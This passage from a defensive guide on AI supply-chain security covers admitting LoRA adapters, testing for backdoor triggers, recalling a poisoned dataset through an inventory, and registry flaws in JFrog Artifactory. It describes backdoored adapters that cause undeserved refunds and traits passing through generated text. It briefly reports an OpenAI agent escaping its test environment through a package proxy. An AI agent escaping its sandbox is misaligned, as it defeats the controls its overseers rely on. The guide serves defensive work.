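| 7. Approval by a second person | One insider acting alone | Two insiders working together |
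| 8. Copy to an internal registry | A publisher or hub intruder who changes the adapter later | An intruder in the internal registry |
| 9. Pinned deployment, with a hash check | An intruder who swaps the internal copy | Anyone whose tampering came before approval |
| 10. Limited release | A maker whose adapter misbehaves with ordinary customers | An attacker who waits for the full release |
| 11. Monitoring | A thief who takes enough refunds to stand out | A thief who takes a few small ones |

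The signature check has to come before the conversion, because conversion changes the file's bytes and the maker's signature no longer matches. After converting the adapter, an engineer can load both versions on the quarantine machine, confirm that every weight is the same, and record the new file's hash.

The quarantine machine should have no passwords, customer data or internet connection. NCSC New Zealand recommends similar isolation for outside datasets, which should move to internal systems only after passing basic security checks.

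The behavioural tests use the exact combination that customers will get: the quantised base model, the shop's own adapter, the Spanish adapter and the approved chat template. If 1,000 requests for undeserved refunds produce no refunds, the shop can be 95% confident that the true refund rate for such requests is below about 0.3%. This estimate does not apply to requests that contain a secret trigger.

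Datasets need a different test. NCSC New Zealand suggests training models on different subsets of the data and comparing them. The shop could train one model with the contractor's dialogues and one without, then send both the same test requests and see which gives more undeserved refunds. The contractor shouldn't write those requests, because someone who tampered with the dialogues could also choose requests that don't reveal it.

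In the limited release, the shop might use the adapter for 5% of its Spanish-speaking customers. If the adapter wrongly grants 1% of refund requests, there is a 98% chance of at least one such mistake in 400 requests. Someone still has to notice the mistake, for example by comparing refunds with the warehouse's record of returned goods.

A plugin that runs on its publisher's server can't go through all these steps, because the organisation has no files to quarantine, convert or copy. The organisation can test how the plugin behaves and block it if its tool descriptions change. Beyond that, it has to rely on limiting what the plugin can do.

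### A short admission policy

The shop can write most of its rules for adapters in a form that software can enforce:

An organisation should admit an adapter to production only if its commit matches the full hash in the request, never "latest", and its signer is the identity the organisation has listed for that maker. The files must match the signed manifest, with nothing missing or extra, and use only safetensors, JSON and plain text. Remote code must be off, the folder must contain no programs, and the chat template must be the organisation's approved copy. The base model must be the exact version the adapter was made for, and the dataset root must be in the organisation's inventory. The adapter must pass tests with that base model and the other adapters it will be used with, and someone other than the requester must approve it. If any of these checks fails, the organisation should reject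 the adapter or record an exception with a reason and an owner.

ON APPROVAL:
    copy the files to the internal registry
    sign their hashes with the shop's approval key
    set the expiry date to 90 days from today

BEFORE EVERY LOAD:
    stop if a hash or the approval signature doesn't match
    stop if the adapter is on the recall list
    if the expiry date has passed, alert the owner and block new deployments
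```

The Coalition for Secure AI recommends checking the signer against the organisation's policy before checking the files. It also advises verifying a model right after download and, ideally, again just before loading it into memory. The second check matters because the file may have sat in storage for months.

Many adapters on public hubs would fail this policy because few publishers sign their work or release a hash of their training data. If the shop still wants the Spanish adapter, it can record an exception and stop the assistant from issuing refunds while the adapter is loaded. An employee would then approve refunds for Spanish-speaking customers. The shop could also train its own Spanish adapter.

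The expiry date makes someone review the adapter again. Scanners improve, as Picklescan did after researchers found that it missed broken files, so a file that passed in March may fail in June. The 90-day period is a judgement, not a standard. An expired adapter keeps running under this policy, because engineers would be tempted to set expiry dates far in the future if expiry shut down the assistant.

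### Limiting the damage when a check fails

If the Spanish adapter has a backdoor that testing doesn't detect, the most useful protection is a rule in the refund service, outside the model. The service can refuse any refund unless the warehouse has recorded the item as returned. A backdoored adapter can make the model request a refund, but it can't change the warehouse's records.

Spending limits also reduce the losses from an attack. If the service can pay up to €50 per request without an employee's approval, an attacker who sends 1,000 requests an hour could take €50,000 an hour. Adding a limit of €1,000 a day caps the loss at €3,000 for an attack that goes unnoticed for three days, but payments to honest customers will also reach that limit on a busy day, such as during a product recall.

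Separate credentials limit what an attacker can access by stealing one of them. The machine that trains models needs to read the dialogues but doesn't need the key for issuing refunds. The shop's approval key should not be stored on the training machine or the registry.

An organisation should download components with tokens that can't publish, so that an attacker who steals one can't use it to upload infected versions of the organisation's own models. According to *Artifactory Self-Managed Releases*, JFrog's setup tool has issued read-only tokens for downloading agent plugins since October 2026, and publishing needs a different token. The firewall still has to block uploads, because an attacker may use their own token.

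Production servers need to reach the internal registry and the order system, and little else. Each permitted connection is still a possible escape route. In the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, OpenAI's agent escaped its test environment through a package proxy, one of its few outside connections.

A sandbox can keep a plugin's code away from the shop's files, but it can't stop a refund plugin from issuing a bad refund, because it has to let the plugin issue refunds.

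### Recalling a poisoned dataset

An AI bill of materials (AIBOM) is a machine-readable inventory of the models, datasets, adapters and software in an AI system. NCSC New Zealand advises organisations to require AIBOMs and keep them up to date. For a recall, the most important entry is what each item came from. Part of the shop's inventory might look like this:

| Item | Came from |
|---|---|
| Support adapter | Base model, the shop's 50,000 dialogues |
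| Spanish adapter | Base model, public Spanish dialogues |
| Merged model | Base model, support adapter, Spanish adapter |
| Customer assistant | Merged model, refund plugin |
| Sample replies | Written by the merged model |
| Sales adapter | Base model, sample replies |
| Sales team's assistant | Base model, sales adapter |
| Staff search tool | Base model, support adapter |

Researchers now report that the public Spanish dialogues are poisoned. The shop's software marks that dataset, then everything that came from it, then everything that came from those items, until it finds nothing new:

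1. Public Spanish dialogues → Spanish adapter
2. Spanish adapter → merged model
3. Merged model → customer assistant and sample replies
4. Sample replies → sales adapter
5. Sales adapter → sales team's assistant

The sales team's assistant may also be compromised, because its adapter learned from text that the merged model wrote, and experiments have shown that a model can pass on a hidden trait through harmless-looking text. The assistant is easy to overlook because it contains neither the poisoned dialogues nor the Spanish adapter. NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025) gives a related warning that bad data can also compromise models built on top of an affected one.

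The shop should withdraw all the marked items first and investigate afterwards. The repairs differ:

| Item | Repair | New training? |
|---|---|---|
| Customer assistant | Merge the base model with the support adapter only | No |
| Spanish adapter | Find another, or train one on clean dialogues | Yes, by someone |
| Sales adapter | Write new sample replies with the repaired assistant and train on those | Yes |
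| Support adapter and staff search tool | None | No |

The shop can repair the customer assistant quickly because it kept the base model and the support adapter as separate files, though the assistant will be worse at Spanish for a while.

The two adapters need new training because training blends the influence of all the examples into the same weights, and nobody can reliably subtract the effect of particular examples afterwards. NCSC New Zealand lists pruning (removing some of a model's weights), compression and further fine-tuning as ways to reduce the risk from poisoned models. But if the shop doesn't know the trigger, it can't tell whether they have removed the backdoor.

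### The internal registry is also a target

An internal registry keeps everything the organisation has approved in one place, which makes it attractive to attackers. Artifactory is a widely used registry program made by JFrog, which also scans models on Hugging Face. It stores software packages, models and, since July 2026, agent plugins. It was also the package proxy through which OpenAI's agent escaped that month.

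On 27 July, JFrog disclosed 13 flaws in Artifactory and rated eight of them high in severity. Several let a user with few rights gain more, in some cases administrator rights. Others let users write to protected parts of the registry or make it send requests to addresses it should not contact. One involved unsafe loading of stored objects, the same kind of weakness that makes pickle files dangerous. Willison (2026) reports that the release notes credit OpenAI staff with finding eight of the flaws, and JFrog described the cooperation in *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026).

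JFrog's cloud customers didn't need to install anything, but companies running their own copy had to upgrade. The main patch was version 7.161.15. According to its release notes, an attacker could combine the flaws into a critical attack if the registry allowed anonymous access, which is off by default.

*JFrog Artifactory Flaws Enable Software Supply Chain Attacks* (Mascellino, 2026) describes two more flaws, from August, that let attackers poison package metadata, the information about each package that download programs rely on. On 28 August, JFrog disclosed a critical flaw that, under the default settings, could give an outsider with no account an administrator's powers. It had published 43 flaws in just over a month. That number partly reflects how closely people were looking, so other registries aren't necessarily safer.

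Attackers began using the critical flaw within three days. The US cyber agency CISA added it to its list of exploited flaws on 2 September, according to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *JFrog security advisory (AV26-867)* (2026). Later that month, *More JFrog Artifactory Bugs Are Under Attack, and All Three Have Patches* (Smith, 2026) reported attacks on three more flaws whose patches had been out for weeks.

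One victim was OpenInfra Europe, part of a foundation that supports open-source cloud software. *OpenInfra Europe's JFrog Artifactory instance breached, packages potentially compromised* (Zorz, 2026) reports that attackers got in on 31 August and that the organisation found out on 15 September, when a legitimate user couldn't get access. The organisation told people to stop using and remove anything they had downloaded between 28 August and 15 September.

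OpenInfra Europe recalled files by date rather than by hash because it didn't yet know which ones the attackers had changed, if any. A company can follow such a recall only if its inventory records where and when it downloaded each file. If the company also has trustworthy hashes from before the break-in, stored somewhere else, it can identify the files that had not changed.

The shop's approval signature protects it in a similar way. An intruder with full control of the registry could replace the Spanish adapter and every hash stored beside it, but couldn't sign the new files without the approval key, so the production server would refuse to load them. The intruder could still delete the adapter or offer an older approved version. To block older versions, the server's settings should name one exact hash.

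The shop can also keep the registry off the public internet, turn off anonymous access and install patches quickly. Quick patching conflicts with the one-week wait, which helps against malicious new releases but would have left the shop open to the August attacks. Security patches for the registry should therefore skip the wait but still go through the signature check.

An organisation should keep its approved components separate from any cache of outside ones. Artifactory, for example, can fetch files from a public hub and store them. This speeds up downloads, but nobody has checked the files. If production servers can read from the cache, an engineer who mistypes a name may receive a stranger's adapter from what looks like the organisation's own registry.

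### What governments advise and require

NSA's *AI Data Security*, the May 2025 guidance that US agencies wrote with partners in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, concentrates on data. NCSC New Zealand published the broader supply-chain guidance on 6 March 2026, revising and expanding an earlier publication, according to Australia's cyber agency (ASD's ACSC, 2026). Both documents are advisory. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act is law, but it covers only "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness.

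| | NSA, May 2025 | NCSC New Zealand, March 2026 | EU AI Act, Article 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Advice | Advice | Binding for high-risk systems |
| Scope | Data | Data, models, software, hardware and services | Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity |
| Outside components | Sign datasets on arrival and ask suppliers to certify them | Quarantine and test data, keep a registry of approved models, require AIBOMs | Where appropriate, prevent, detect and respond to poisoning of training data and pre-trained components |
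| What it leaves open | How to filter out bad data | How well security tools work | Which technical measures are enough |

Article 15 does not yet apply. The rules for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation postponed them. That regulation took effect on 27 July, according to Cooley. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new date as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring and credit. For AI in regulated products such as machinery, the date is 2 August 2028.

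The shop's assistant probably isn't high-risk, since it answers questions and handles refunds. That would change if the shop used it to decide which customers could buy a washing machine on credit.

Some of the agencies' advice now looks less useful. The NSA guidance suggests adding clean data to "outnumber" a small number of poisoned examples, but this made very little difference in the later experiments with Llama. The guidance also suggests that sudden changes in a model's performance point to an attack, while gradual ones are more likely to be natural drift. This can help detect crude attacks, but not a backdoor that stays inactive until it is triggered.

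The NSA wants suppliers to certify that their data and models contain no known compromised data, but an honest supplier can sign that statement for a poisoned dataset if nobody has found the poison. The certificate is still worth having, because it gives the supplier a reason to check and the organisation a basis for a claim against the supplier if the statement was false.

NCSC New Zealand recommends reproducible builds, in which users assemble a model from its components and compare the result with a published hash. This can work for merging adapters and sometimes for quantisation, but usually not for training.

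A third document, A&O Shearman's *CISA and ASDs ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems* (2026), may be more relevant to the refund plugin. It describes a guide that agencies from five countries published on 1 May for organisations that build or use AI agents.

### Cost, delay and the temptation to go around the gate

Admitting adapters takes staff time, which is a good reason to use fewer of them. If the first review takes two working days and each 90-day renewal takes half a day, one adapter takes four working days in its first year, and ten take 40.

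Testing mostly uses computer time. Three adapters that the assistant can switch on or off make eight combinations, or 16 at two levels of precision. Running 1,000 test requests on each of the 16, at two seconds per request, takes nearly nine hours. The shop can save most of that time by testing only the combinations it will deploy.

The registry needs upkeep too. JFrog released at least 11 updates to one version line of Artifactory in the 14 weeks after 27 July. A small company may do better with a hosted registry, where the vendor installs the patches, but the company then has to trust the vendor's security.

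A more serious objection is that strict approval rules encourage people to bypass them. An engineer with a Friday deadline may not wait two weeks for approval, and may instead download the adapter to a laptop, test it with real customer chats and copy the file into production under another name. The organisation then has the same risk as before, but no record of it. The incentive is obvious, though there seem to be no good figures on how often this happens with AI components.

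The shop can respond by matching the checks to what a component can reach:

| Use | Checks |
|---|---|
| Experiment in a sandbox, with invented data and no credentials | Quarantine and automatic scans |
| Internal tool that only reads company documents | The same, plus a signature check, basic tests and restricted network access |
| Customer service with the power to issue refunds | The full process |

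With lighter checks for experiments, an engineer can try a new adapter the same afternoon and will need the full review only if the experiment works. However, a harmless experiment can gradually become a product without the full review. The organisation can prevent this by making production servers reject any file without the approval signature. Renaming the file doesn't bypass this check, because the signature is still missing.

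The server can't stop someone from installing an unapproved skill on a laptop that is logged in to the order system. To prevent that, the shop has to restrict what employees' own accounts can do and answer approval requests quickly enough that people keep making them.
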